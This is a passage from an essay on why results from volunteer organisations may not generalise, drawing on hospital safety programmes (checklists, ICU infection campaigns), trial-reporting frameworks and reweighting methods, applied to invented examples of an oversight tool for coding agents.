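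The South Carolina study compared hospitals that completed the programme's twelve steps with hospitals that did not, over the same years. The two groups had similar death rates and trends before the programme. But nobody knew at the start which hospitals would finish, and a hospital with stable managers and cooperative surgeons is more likely both to complete the steps and to reduce deaths in other ways. Similar earlier trends do not rule this out, because a hospital's ability to improve may have made no difference until it had a reason to use it. Rising mortality at the other hospitals also accounted for more than a quarter of the gap that opened between the groups, although that rise could easily be chance.

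Urbach and Dimick noted that deaths across South Carolina did not clearly change. With 40% of surgery in hospitals that completed the programme, the table implies that the statewide death rate fell from about 3.45% to 3.36%. That is weak evidence against the checklist, since most surgery took place in hospitals that had not completed the programme. It does show how much the headline 22% reduction in deaths depends on which hospitals count as having taken part. Haynes and Gawande accepted the criticism that such studies may simply identify "improvers", but replied that even highly motivated teams need tools.

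### Michigan's fight against bloodstream infections

Patients in intensive care often have a catheter in a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. In October 2003, a programme to reduce these infections and other hazards invited every Michigan hospital with an adult intensive care unit to take part. It encouraged staff to wash their hands, use sterile barriers and the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid inserting catheters at the groin, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. Units got a checklist, and staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step, except in emergencies. Team leaders received coaching, joined conference calls every two weeks and attended statewide meetings.

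Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) report results from 103 intensive care units in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient had a catheter) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. Using a statistical model, they estimated a 66% reduction.

These volunteers had 85% of the state's intensive care beds, so they made up most of the target population. Most of the hospitals that stayed out were small, and the programme had worked slightly better in small hospitals than in large ones. Selection within Michigan was therefore a smaller problem than the lack of a comparison group. The researchers had no infection data from units outside the programme, and they could not assign start dates at random because every team wanted to choose its own.

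Forty units had no baseline data because they adopted the practices immediately, and another eight did not report any. But among the 53 units with complete records, the estimated reduction was even larger, at 85%.

Later studies suggest that the programme had some effect, but that part of the improvement would have happened anyway. Older patients' chance of dying fell by about 24% in Michigan and by 16% in surrounding states without the programme, according to HealthExec's *BMJ: Michigan ICU initiative reduces healthcare-associated risks*. On those figures, only a third of Michigan's fall was particular to Michigan. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly faster in Michigan. It also cites a trial elsewhere that randomly assigned hospitals to the programme, in which infections fell faster than the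 general trend.

### Matching Michigan

England copied the programme between 2009 and 2011 in a project called Matching Michigan. *'Matching Michigan'* (Bion, Richardson and colleagues, 2013) reports data from 215 of the country's 223 intensive care units. In adult units, infections fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, a drop of 60%. In a simple before-and-after comparison, this would have looked like a successful replication.

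But the English units joined in four groups at different times, so the researchers could track those still waiting. Infection rates in the waiting groups fell as fast as in the groups already taking part. Each new group started at about the level the previous group had reached, and the decline did not speed up after staff training. Infections that patients acquired before reaching intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell in parallel.

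Much of the fall in infections was already under way before the programme began. *Generalisability and Cost-Impact of Antibiotic-Impregnated Central Venous Catheters* reports that bloodstream infections in English children's intensive care units had declined steadily since 2003. The Department of Health had made the main precautions official policy in 2007, two years before the programme. The programme itself may have contributed nothing or a modest amount. Dixon-Woods and colleagues point out that the units waiting to join were not true controls, since they faced the same publicity and pressure and knew they would join later.

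Dixon-Woods and colleagues also visited 17 of the participating units. One had transformed its practice because of the programme, five had strengthened work they were already doing, and 11 had changed little. Only two consistently used a checklist while inserting catheters. Many staff thought they had already solved the problem, and in one unit somebody had crossed out the title on the project file and written "Exceeding Michigan". In the unit that transformed its practice, the new data showed an unexpectedly high infection rate, and a determined senior doctor used the programme to bring it down to zero.

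### What changed besides volunteering

In both cases, the later programme reached organisations that might not have volunteered, but it also differed in other ways.

| | Checklist pilot | Ontario | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 1.5% of patients died | 0.71% died | 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days |
| Support | Researchers' programme to introduce the checklist | Some training at 97 of 101 hospitals, with no common standard | Coaching, regular calls and repeated statewide meetings | Two training events per group, and poorly attended online sessions |
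| Fidelity (how closely staff followed the practice) | Staff knew they were in a study | Hospitals reported their own use | Not measured | Checklist use patchy in the units visited |
| Outcome measure | Deaths in hospital after inpatient surgery | Deaths in hospital or within 30 days, including outpatients | Infections counted by infection-control staff independent of the unit | Infections counted by a method each unit chose |
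| Period | 2007–2008 | 2008–2010 | 2004–2005 | 2009–2011 |

Some of these differences are hard to judge even with the figures. England's baseline was about half of Michigan's average, but a few units with very high rates pulled that average up. Half of the Michigan units with baseline data had 2.7 or fewer infections per 1,000 catheter-days. The pilot recorded complications in 11% of patients before the checklist, and Ontario in under 4%. But Ontario's figures came from administrative records, which can miss complications that a review of patients' notes would find.

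Critics of the Ontario study stress the difference in support most, and Scotland's result fits their view. As with active deployment at Penda Health, the argument is that a tool may need coaching to work. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals ran some kind of training or special programme, so the difference in support is one of degree.

### What a smaller later effect proves

A smaller effect after a mandate proves that the early result was a poor forecast for the later programme. Anyone who expected Ontario's policy to halve surgical deaths within months was wrong, whatever the reason. It does not prove that the volunteers benefited more than other organisations, because the early estimate may have been wrong about the volunteers themselves:

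early estimate − later estimate = (true early effect − true later effect) + (early error − later error)

The first bracket contains real differences, such as in the kind of organisation, the support and how well staff use the tool. The second contains measurement errors, such as crediting a tool with a trend that had already begun.

A safety tool's estimated effect can shrink as the tool spreads, even if it helps later teams more than it helped the volunteers. In the invented case, the oversight tool prevents 2 incidents per 1,000 tasks among the volunteers and 2.5 among the other teams. Suppose the volunteers had 6 incidents per 1,000 tasks the year before and would have had 4 this year without the tool, because coding agents were improving. With the tool they have 2, so a before-and-after comparison gives an effect of 4, twice the real one. A regulator then requires the tool everywhere,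 and a study with a sound comparison group finds that it prevents 2.5 in the remaining teams. The estimated effect has fallen by more than a third, although the real effect is higher in these teams than it was among the volunteers.

Mandates bring in the reluctant organisations that voluntary studies miss, but if everyone adopts at once, nobody is left for comparison. Ontario's researchers had to compare each hospital with its own past. England's staggered start kept a partial comparison group for a while, which was enough to change the interpretation of a 60% fall.

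The hospital studies show that a practice can work less well than expected when it spreads, but they don't show how much of the shortfall comes from moving beyond volunteers. Opower's trials avoid much of this uncertainty because each site had its own randomised comparison group, and the effect still declined from early sites to later ones.

### When later users get a better tool

Early adopters can also do worse than later ones because they get an immature product. The surgical checklist hardly changed between the pilot and Ontario, where 83 of the 92 hospitals that supplied a copy used a standard version. Software, by contrast, can improve a great deal after its first customers get it. At Penda Health, early users of AI Consult got slow answers and unreliable alerts, which the developers later fixed.

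The argument is especially strong for tools built on AI models, which AI companies replace within months. METR's two trials of AI coding tools show how quickly a result can go out of date. The first found that AI slowed developers down, while the second, which began months later, found inconclusive evidence of a speedup. A company that had used the first result to forecast its own experience a year later might have wrongly predicted a slowdown.

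When a tool is updated as it spreads, later users differ from the volunteers and also use a different version. Suppose 100 volunteer teams use version 1, which prevents 2 incidents per 1,000 tasks, and the other 900 teams later install version 2, which prevents 2.5. If version 1 would also have prevented 2.5 in those 900 teams, the update did not reduce their incidents further. If version 1 would have prevented only 1, the update prevented another 1.5 and hid that version 1 was twice as effective for the volunteers. We cannot tell from the two measured rates which of these happened.

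A newer model does not guarantee a better safety tool. Penda spent months adjusting its alerts to one model and one set of clinics, and a replacement may need the same work again. The systems being monitored also change. If a new coding agent makes fewer obvious mistakes, a monitor has less to catch, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. If improved agents reduce incidents in every team, a monitor installed at the same time would get the credit, as Matching Michigan might have without its waiting groups.

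A vendor can separate some of these changes by running both versions of the tool on the same recorded tasks from volunteers and later adopters. This would show how much more the new version detects and whether it detects more in some teams than in others. It would not show whether staff in the later teams act on the warnings. To learn that, the vendor would have to measure incidents after the tool is in use.

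## Measuring how far the studied teams resemble the rest

The hospitals that volunteered for Michigan's infection programme had 85% of the state's intensive care beds, so selection within the state was a small problem. Few reports on AI safety tools contain a comparable figure, because calculating one requires counting the organisations that stayed out. Health researchers use two schemes to describe how closely a study reflects ordinary practice. RE-AIM covers who takes part in a programme and how fully they use it, and PRECIS-2 rates the design of a trial.

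### The five dimensions of RE-AIM

Glasgow, Vogt and Boles proposed RE-AIM in 1999, when most published research concentrated on efficacy and gave practitioners little idea of where else a programme would work. RE-AIM stands for reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance. According to *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework*, a review by the framework's developers 20 years later, the main goal was to get researchers to report on all five, not necessarily to make every programme do well on all of them.

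Adoption is the share of eligible organisations and staff that take up a programme, and reach is the share of the intended people or cases that it covers. For both, researchers should give the absolute number, compare those who take part with those who do not, and explain why some declined. Effectiveness is the change in outcomes, including any harm. Implementation is how closely staff follow the programme as designed and what that costs. Maintenance is whether the programme and its effects last, often for six months or more.

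Each dimension needs a numerator and a denominator, and both depend on whether the analyst is counting organisations, staff or cases. The table gives one set of definitions for a tool that checks coding agents. To measure effectiveness, the analyst compares the rate in the table with the rate without the tool.

| Dimension | Organisations | Staff | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Organisations with the tool ÷ all that run coding agents | Staff who use the tool ÷ all who supervise agents in organisations that have it | Not applicable |
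| Reach | Tasks checked ÷ all tasks in organisations with the tool | Tasks checked ÷ all tasks of staff who use it | Tasks checked ÷ all tasks in the target population |
| Effectiveness | Incidents ÷ all tasks in organisations with the tool | Incidents ÷ all tasks of staff who use it | Incidents ÷ tasks checked |
| Implementation | Organisations that run the tool as designed ÷ all that have it | Staff who handle alerts as trained ÷ all who use it | Alerts handled as intended ÷ all alerts |
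| Maintenance | Organisations still running the tool after a year ÷ all that installed it | Staff still using it after a year ÷ all who started | Share of tasks checked after a year ÷ share checked at the start |

### From 10% of organisations to 3% of tasks

Suppose 1,000 organisations each have 10 people supervising coding agents, and each person's agents run 100 tasks a month. If 10% of the organisations adopt the tool, 60% of their staff use it, and those staff run it on 50% of their tasks, it checks

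0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.03

or 3% of all tasks, which is 30,000 out of a million. The vendor could truthfully report that most staff at its customers use the tool, although 97% of tasks run without it.

The multiplication works here because the organisations are equal in size and each percentage applies to the group left by the previous one. If the 100 adopters each ran five times as many tasks as the other organisations, they would account for 36% of all tasks, and the tool would check 10.7% of tasks instead of 3%. If the 50% instead means the share of all tasks in the adopting organisations, it already accounts for the staff who do not use the tool, and the answer is 10% × 50% = 5%. Dividing the number of checked tasks by the total number of tasks avoids both mistakes.

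Multiplying coverage by an effect is riskier. In the original invented case, the tool prevents 2 serious incidents per 1,000 tasks, averaged over all the volunteer teams' work. With 10% adoption, the average incident rate across all 1,000 teams falls by 0.2 per 1,000 tasks. Multiplying 2 by the 3% coverage would give 0.06, which is too low because the average of 2 already includes unchecked tasks.

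Coverage can also be misleading if staff leave the tool off for their riskiest work, as some German radiologists did when they used their ordinary viewer for suspicious images. A tool that checks 3% of tasks might then check only 1% of the riskiest ones.

### What studies usually leave out

Researchers describe the people in their studies much more often than the organisations. *A systematic review of reach, adoption, implementation and maintenance of Internet-based interventions* covers 54 studies of online programmes to prevent eating disorders. On average, the studies included 63% of the recommended information about reach but only 24% of that about adoption. Questions about settings, such as schools or clinics, applied to 49 of the studies. Of these, one reported how representative its settings were, one gave reasons why settings declined to take part, and none described the settings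 the researchers had not approached.

Reporting was similarly poor in *Rural physical activity interventions in the United States*, where the typical article reported 5 of 21 items on adoption. Some reviews have found higher rates. *Is it time to RE-AIM?* gives 67% for programmes to prevent HIV among young women in sub-Saharan Africa. But reviewers use different checklists. *Optimising the implementation of digital-supported interventions*, a review of 27 studies on heart disease, gives 54% for adoption, which is the average reporting rate for three items: the programme's location (100%), the staff it required (63%) and further details about those staff (0%). A study could report all three without stating how many clinics refused to take part.

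Reported adoption rates are high. *Fidelity to and comparative results across behavioral interventions*, a review of 82 programmes, found average adoption rates of 75% for settings and 79% for staff. These averages exclude studies that reported no rate, and a team whose invitations mostly failed may be less inclined to report one.

The choice of denominator can also make adoption look high. *The CARE Plus study* reports every step of recruitment for a trial of extra support for patients with several illnesses, which lets readers see how the final group was selected. The researchers wrote to 76 eligible general practices in deprived parts of Glasgow. Within two weeks 26 replied, and 12 were willing to take part, which is 46% of those that replied but 16% of those eligible. The researchers then chose eight of the 12 because they had taken part in earlier projects to improve quality, experience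 that might make a new programme easier to run.

### PRECIS-2 and the trial that excluded troubled nursing homes

Each of the nine domains in PRECIS-2 gets a score from 1 (ideal conditions) to 5 (usual practice). *An application of PRECIS-2 to evaluate trial design*, which applies the scheme to a trial of help for smokers in Ireland, divides the domains into three groups:

| Group | Domains |
|---|---|
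| Who is in the trial, and where | Eligibility, recruitment, setting |
| How staff deliver the programme | Organisation (expertise and resources), flexibility in delivery, flexibility in adherence |
| Data and analysis | Follow-up, primary outcome, primary analysis |

Researchers can plot the nine scores on a wheel to see which parts of a trial are furthest from ordinary practice. The second Penda Health trial would probably score high on adherence because it added no incentives to use AI Consult, but all its clinics belonged to a chain that had helped create the tool.

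In PRECIS-2, the recruitment domain rates how much extra effort researchers make to enrol participants, and the setting domain rates how different the trial's settings are from those of usual care. None of the PRECIS-2 scores is an adoption rate. A trial could score well on setting because it took place in an ordinary clinic, even if that clinic was the only one in its city that agreed to join. *Inclusivity of the target population in orthopaedic surgical randomised trials* rated 24 of 26 trials as very or rather pragmatic on recruitment but only 16 on setting, so a good recruitment score is weak evidence that a trial took place in a usual care setting.

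The PROVEN trial resembled ordinary practice in many ways but left out unusual sites. It involved two for-profit US chains with 456 homes in 32 states, and tested videos meant to help nursing home patients and their families plan future care. *Barriers and facilitators to implementing a pragmatic trial* reports that the chains' own managers introduced the videos like any other new programme, that every patient in the homes that received them was eligible, and that staff did not know the programme was part of a trial. The researchers measured results with data the homes already collected.

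*A dynamic application of PRECIS-2 to evaluate implementation* notes that a home could take part only if it had more than 50 beds, served both short-stay and long-stay patients, and, in the opinion of corporate leaders, had no serious organisational or regulatory problems. These rules left 360 homes. The results therefore cannot show how the programme works in homes that leaders considered troubled, though excluding them may have been sensible, since a home in crisis has more urgent work than showing videos. Similarly, if a company tested an oversight tool in every department except those in difficulty, it would not learn how the tool works in those departments, where incidents may be most common.

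*Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent* introduces PRECIS-2-PS, a version of PRECIS-2 for trials that try to change what staff do. It fits oversight tools better than the original, which assumes the participants are patients. With either version, researchers still need to compare the sites that joined with those that did not.

### Comparing sites that joined with sites that did not

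*Baseline representativeness of patients in clinics* (Wartko, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) makes such a comparison for PROUD, a US trial of a nurse-led programme to treat opioid addiction in primary care. Leaders of each health system had chosen the trial clinics. The researchers compared ten of these with 20 other clinics from the same five health systems, most picked at random from those of roughly similar size. Because the researchers used existing medical records, the other clinics did not have to volunteer.

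With almost 590,000 patients, even trivial differences would be statistically significant. The researchers therefore used the standardised mean difference, which does not grow with the size of the sample:

standardised difference = (average in trial clinics − average in other clinics) / standard deviation

Patients' average age was 48.5 in the trial clinics and 50.2 in the others, with a standard deviation of about 18 years, so the standardised difference was about 0.1. Researchers often treat anything below 0.1 as unimportant. Some other differences were larger. For example, patients of the trial clinics lived in poorer neighbourhoods, with a median household income of $54,000 compared with $60,000 for patients of the other clinics, a standardised difference of 0.22.

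In the two years before the trial, the trial clinics provided 8.0 patient-years of medication for opioid addiction per 10,000 patients, and the other clinics provided 7.0. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.9 to 5.0, so the true difference may be anywhere from about 40% less treatment in the trial clinics to 70% more. Wartko and colleagues concluded that the trial clinics were representative of similar clinics in the same health systems, but 30 clinics are too few to show how close the resemblance is.

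The records also lacked data on clinicians' attitudes at the other clinics, which may matter most. A clinic assigned to the programme needed at least three clinicians willing to obtain permission to prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. Such willingness could affect both which clinics joined and how well the programme worked. Only 6 of 11 health systems had been able to find two suitable clinics.

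Three trials in UK general practice allow simpler comparisons: *Adolescent seasonal allergic rhinitis and the impact of health-care professional training*, *Automated recruitment and randomisation for an efficient randomised controlled trial* and *Multi-faceted intervention to improve management of antibiotics for children*.

| Trial | Practices that joined | Size compared with other practices | Other comparisons |
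|---|---|---|---|
| Hay fever care for teenagers | 38, compared with 204 that did not | Scotland: 6,562 patients and 6,971. England: 8,707 and 7,464 | Similar levels of deprivation |
| Recruitment methods in two London boroughs | 18, compared with 71 that did not | 8,093 or 11,269 patients, depending on the recruitment method, and 6,554 | Almost identical quality scores where practices recruited patients themselves |
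| Antibiotics for children with coughs | 294 | 62% had many child patients for their area | 43% had high antibiotic dispensing for their area |

Larger practices were more likely to join two of the three trials, perhaps because they had more staff for the extra work. The antibiotics trial also shows something like the healthy-adopter effect. It was meant to improve antibiotic use, but the practices that joined already tended to dispense fewer antibiotics than their neighbours, which would leave them less to improve.

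These comparisons don't establish a general rule for how much volunteer sites differ from other sites. The most useful characteristic to compare is the one the programme is meant to change, measured before it begins. For an oversight tool, this is the rate of serious incidents. Comparing the number of employees would be a poor substitute.

### Which US hospitals check their AI models

Some of the best data on who carries out an AI safety procedure come from US hospitals. Many use predictive AI, such as models that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. A model that worked elsewhere may be less accurate for a hospital's own patients, so a careful hospital tests it on local data.

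*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest published national figures on these checks. In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had checked at least a few of their models for accuracy, 74% had checked for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after introducing them. Fewer hospitals had done so for all or most of their models, and those shares varied widely.

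| Hospitals | Use predictive AI | Of users, checked all or most models for accuracy | For bias | After introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Customers of the leading records supplier | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other suppliers | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |
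| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Multiplying the first two columns suggests that about 65% of system hospitals use predictive AI and check most of it for accuracy, compared with about 15% of independent hospitals. Evidence from local checks could therefore be heavily weighted toward system hospitals. A researcher who collected results from hospitals with thorough checks would learn little about independent hospitals that use the same models without checking them.

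For-profit hospitals had the highest rates, and their rates were almost the same for each kind of check, perhaps because a few large chains set a single policy for all their hospitals. If so, 222 hospitals represent far fewer independent decisions, just as Opower's 111 trials came from only 58 utilities.

The survey also relies on volunteers, since only 51% of hospitals responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to allow for characteristics such as size, ownership and region, but a hospital with nobody in charge of AI may be less likely to respond than a similar hospital with an AI committee. When asked how many of their models they had checked for accuracy, 15% of respondents answered "don't know" and about 3% said none. The share that had checked at least a few could therefore be between 82% and 97%, even if every other answer was correct.

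More recent data cover adoption but not checking. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025, with 77% using generative AI, which produces text such as clinical notes, and 69% using predictive AI. Hospitals were more likely to have AI if they were large, belonged to a multi-hospital system, used Epic's records software or had high operating margins.

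The share of hospitals with predictive AI built into their records system was 71% in the 2024 survey and 57% in the 2025 survey, but this is not evidence that hospitals abandoned their models. The two surveys worded the question differently and used different denominators. Chang and colleagues left out hospitals that answered "don't know", while Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users.

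The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) asked each hospital what share of its predictive and generative models had been checked locally. As of early December 2026, no results from those questions appear to have been published.

### Which developers of AI agents disclose safety tests

Outside hospitals, researchers often have to rely on what developers choose to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent AI agents available at the end of 2025. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards, which are documents describing safety tests. A card for the underlying model is less informative,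 because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

The index has eight safety entries for each agent, and 135 of the 240 were empty. Large AI companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported most consistently. Claude Code had information in all eight entries, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had it in one. Among agents that businesses use to automate their work, 66% of the entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat-based agents.

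A developer with an empty entry may still have done testing. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. Developers may withhold good results to protect trade secrets, or bad ones to protect sales. The published results therefore come from a self-selected group, and readers cannot tell from the index whether that group's tests went better or worse than those of other developers.

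The 30 agents are not a random sample either. To qualify, an agent had to attract substantial public interest, or its developer had to be worth at least $1 billion or belong to certain industry safety initiatives. The index excludes companies' internal agents and those limited to a single field. Disclosure could be rarer among small developers, so the share of all AI agents that lack published safety results may differ from the five in six found in the index.

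### Missing denominators

A vendor of an oversight tool knows how many customers it has, but usually not how many organisations run AI agents without its tool. *NC CLASP* describes the same problem in a programme that taught health workers in North Carolina to use antibiotics carefully. The programme reached 210 of the state's 422 long-term care homes (49.8%). It also reached outpatient clinics, but the organisers could not calculate what share because nobody knew how many clinics the state had.

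Hospitals may soon provide part of the count for AI agents. The American Hospital Association's *2026 AHA Information Technology IT Survey* (2026) asks for the first time whether hospitals use agentic AI, which can complete tasks such as scheduling by itself. But its questions about local checks cover only predictive and generative AI, so the answers could show how many hospitals use agents but not how many test or monitor them.

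Within organisations, the missing figures are how many people supervise agents and how many tasks the agents run, with and without a monitor. For many business agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers could monitor individual runs. Twelve of the 30 agents offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. An organisation without such records cannot calculate reach even for its own staff.

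Vendors could also publish the number of alerts as a denominator. The German breast screening study counted every step from an alert to a diagnosis, which showed how often radiologists rejected the tool's advice. A vendor that reports only the incidents its monitor stopped leaves out the alerts that nobody read. The number of organisations that declined the tool is often missing too, even for volunteer testing programmes that publish lists of participants.

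### What a field report should state

Guidelines for pragmatic trials already recommend reporting how many clinics the researchers approached and why some declined, as Wartko and colleagues note. *An adaptable implementation package targeting evidence-based indicators in primary care* shows how little space this takes. The researchers invited 243 UK general practices, 56 opted out, mostly because of workload, and nine were ineligible for other reasons, which left 178. A field report on an AI safety tool should state:

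- which organisations the conclusion is meant to cover, and how many of them, their staff and their tasks there are, or that the total is unknown
- how many organisations the vendor or researchers approached, how many agreed, and why the others declined or were turned away
- how participants compare with the rest in size, safety staffing and, above all, serious incidents before the tool arrived
- what share of staff used the tool, what share of tasks it checked, and whether the unchecked tasks were riskier
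- how many alerts the tool raised, and how many staff read and acted on
- what training, coaching and technical help participants received, and who paid for it
- which version of the tool and of its AI model was in use, and when
- how many organisations dropped out, and who could withhold results

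## Adjusting volunteer results to a wider population

An analyst who knows how volunteer teams differ from other teams can sometimes correct the result for those differences. The analyst estimates the tool's effect separately for each type of team among the volunteers, then averages these effects, weighting each by that type's share of the target population. Statisticians call this transporting the effect. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, define transportability as "a license to transfer causal effects" from experiments to a new population in which researchers can only observe.

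### Averaging over the right mix of teams

Suppose that in the invented case the tool's effect depends on one trait, which is whether a team has a dedicated reviewer, an engineer whose main job is to check what the agents do. Teams with a reviewer already catch many errors, so the tool prevents fewer incidents there. They make up 80% of the volunteers but only 20% of all 1,000 teams. The vendor runs a randomised trial among the volunteers and, leaving chance aside, finds these effects:

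| Teams | Change in incidents per 1,000 tasks | Share of volunteers | Share of all teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a dedicated reviewer | −1.85 | 80% | 20% |
| Without one | −2.6 | 20% | 80% |

The volunteers' average is 0.8 × (−1.85) + 0.2 × (−2.6) = −2.0. With the mix of all 1,000 teams, the average is 0.2 × (−1.85) + 0.8 × (−2.6) = −2.45, which is the population effect. The only thing the analyst needed to know about the other 900 teams was how many have a reviewer. The general formula is

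population effect = Σ P(X=x) × E[Y₁ − Y₀ | A=1, X=x]

X is the type of team, P(X=x) is the share of the target population that belongs to type x, and Σ means adding up over all types. The last term is the average effect among volunteers of type x.

The analyst can ignore differences between the volunteers and the wider population that do not change the tool's effect. But the adjustment usually has to include baseline risk, because the absolute effect can depend on it even when the relative effect does not.

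Adjusting for the wrong measure can also make an estimate worse. Pearl and Bareinboim diagram the suspected differences between two populations and use the diagram to derive whether the available data are enough to estimate in one population an effect measured in the other. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) includes a diagram of two populations that have the same mix of ages but differ in how another measured trait depends on age. A similar problem would arise if volunteers and other teams were equally likely to have a reviewer, but volunteers were more likely to report one in a survey because they understood the question differently. The volunteers' average would already be correct, and reweighting by the survey answers would introduce an error.

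### Conditions for a correct answer

The calculation gives the right answer only if the analyst has measured every effect modifier that differs between volunteers and other teams. Volunteers and non-volunteers of the same type must gain equally from the tool on average. In *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018) call a slightly stricter version of this condition "strong and untestable". Nobody has observed non-volunteers using the tool, so the data cannot show whether they would gain as much.

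Every type of team in the target population also has to appear among the volunteers. If all the volunteers had a reviewer, the trial would provide no information about the 80% of teams without one. The analyst could then limit the conclusion to teams with reviewers. *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial* (2019) points out that this condition applies only to the traits needed for the adjustment. A trial in one country can still provide information about another if teams of the same type gain equally in both.

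Finally, the tool and the support that comes with it have to stay the same. *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* (2019) describes the aim as estimating what would happen if everyone received both the treatment and the experience of being in the trial. The adjusted figure of −2.45 therefore applies only if users get the same support as the volunteers. *Comparing randomized trials* (2026) shows that two trials can give different results even for the same kind of people, because taking part may affect them differently in each trial.

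### Weights and what they cost

Instead of averaging separate effects, an analyst can give each volunteer team a weight:

weight = type's share of the population / type's share of the volunteers

Each team with a reviewer gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and each team without one gets 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The 80 volunteer teams with a reviewer then count as 20 teams, and the 20 without one count as 80. These weights make the volunteers match a chosen population, whereas the overlap weights in the German breast screening study gave more weight to examinations that could have gone to either viewer.

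The same weights can be calculated from each type's probability of volunteering. Of the 200 teams with a reviewer, 80 volunteered (0.4), and of the 800 without one, 20 did (0.025). Dividing the overall rate of 0.1 by these probabilities again gives 0.25 and 4. This method is more practical when there are many traits and few teams share the same combination, because a statistical model can estimate the probability of volunteering from all the traits at once.

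Weighting makes the estimate less precise, since 20 teams now supply 80% of the answer. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 100² / (80 × 0.25² + 20 × 4²) = 10,000 / 325 ≈ 31

If results vary about as much among teams with a reviewer as among teams without one, the 100 volunteer teams provide as much information as 31 equally weighted teams, and the confidence interval is about 1.8 times as wide as it would be if all 100 were weighted equally. If only 5 of the 100 had no reviewer, the effective sample size would be about 8.

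Dahabreh and colleagues compared weighting with two alternatives. Outcome modelling uses the trial data to predict results for people with the target population's traits. Doubly robust methods combine these predictions with weights, and they give the right answer in large samples if the model of either outcomes or participation is correct. In simulated trials of 200 people from a cohort of 2,000, strong self-selection made the unadjusted estimate 0.77 too high, when the true effect was about 0.9. Weighting removed over 90% of that error but multiplied the variance by 13. Outcome modelling removed the error without raising the variance, but the simulation supplied it with a correct model, which real analysts can't count on.

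Their real example is a trial of heart surgery in which 780 of 2,099 eligible patients agreed to have their treatment assigned at random. Surgery lowered these patients' ten-year risk of death by 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.7 points lower to 2.7 points higher. For the patients who declined, the adjusted estimates were reductions of 1.3 to 1.9 points, with similarly wide intervals. The adjustment was small compared with the uncertainty because the two groups were alike on the seven traits used. The adjustment was possible only because the researchers had recorded the traits of those who declined. A vendor could collect similar data by asking every team that turns down a tool a few questions about its staffing and past incidents.

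### Tipton's generalizability index

Before adjusting, an analyst can measure how much the volunteers differ from the target population. In 2011, the statistician Elizabeth Stuart and colleagues suggested comparing the two groups' average probabilities of taking part, according to *Measuring Clinical Trial Generalizability*. In the invented case, the average probability is 0.325 among the volunteers and 0.1 among all teams, a gap of 1.5 standard deviations.

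Elizabeth Tipton, who studies the design of education trials, proposed in 2014 to compare the whole distributions of these probabilities. Her generalizability index runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means greater similarity, as the documentation of the software function *Calculate Generalizability Index* explains. With a few distinct types, the analyst multiplies each type's share of the volunteers by its share of the population, takes the square root and adds up the results:

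√(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8

The index would be 1 if the two mixes were identical and 0 if they had no type in common. Even with a score of 0.8, the adjustment in this case reduces the effective sample by more than two thirds. The index also doesn't reflect which traits matter, so it would still be 0.8 if reviewers made no difference to the tool's effect and no adjustment were necessary.

Tipton and colleagues have applied the index to schools in US education trials. A policy brief from Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research reports that Florida, California and Texas were overrepresented, while 46% of states had no schools in any of the trials reviewed. If a state's policies affect how well a programme works, reweighting the schools in the trials cannot correct for the missing states.

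### When the missing trait is management's commitment

Suppose now that the tool prevents 1.5 more incidents per 1,000 tasks where managers insist that staff act on alerts, and that nobody recorded which teams have such managers. Among volunteers of both types, 90% have them, compared with 40% of all teams. The trial would find the same effects as before, but they would no longer apply to the teams that did not volunteer.

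| Teams | Effect among volunteers | True average effect in all such teams |
|---|---|---|
| With a dedicated reviewer | −1.85 | −1.10 |
| Without one | −2.6 | −1.85 |
| All, using the population's mix | −2.45 | −1.70 |

Adjusting for reviewers made the forecast worse. The adjusted estimate exaggerates the effect by 0.75, compared with 0.3 for the volunteers' raw average of −2.0. The raw average contained two errors that partly cancelled, and the adjustment removed only one of them.

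Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, express the error as a product:

error = strength of the missing trait × its imbalance

Strength is how much the trait changes the effect, here 1.5. Imbalance is how much more common the trait is among volunteers of the same type, here 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The product is 0.75. If either factor is zero, leaving out the trait does no harm. In one of their examples, a technology company tests a feature on enthusiasts who joined a beta programme and then releases it to everyone.

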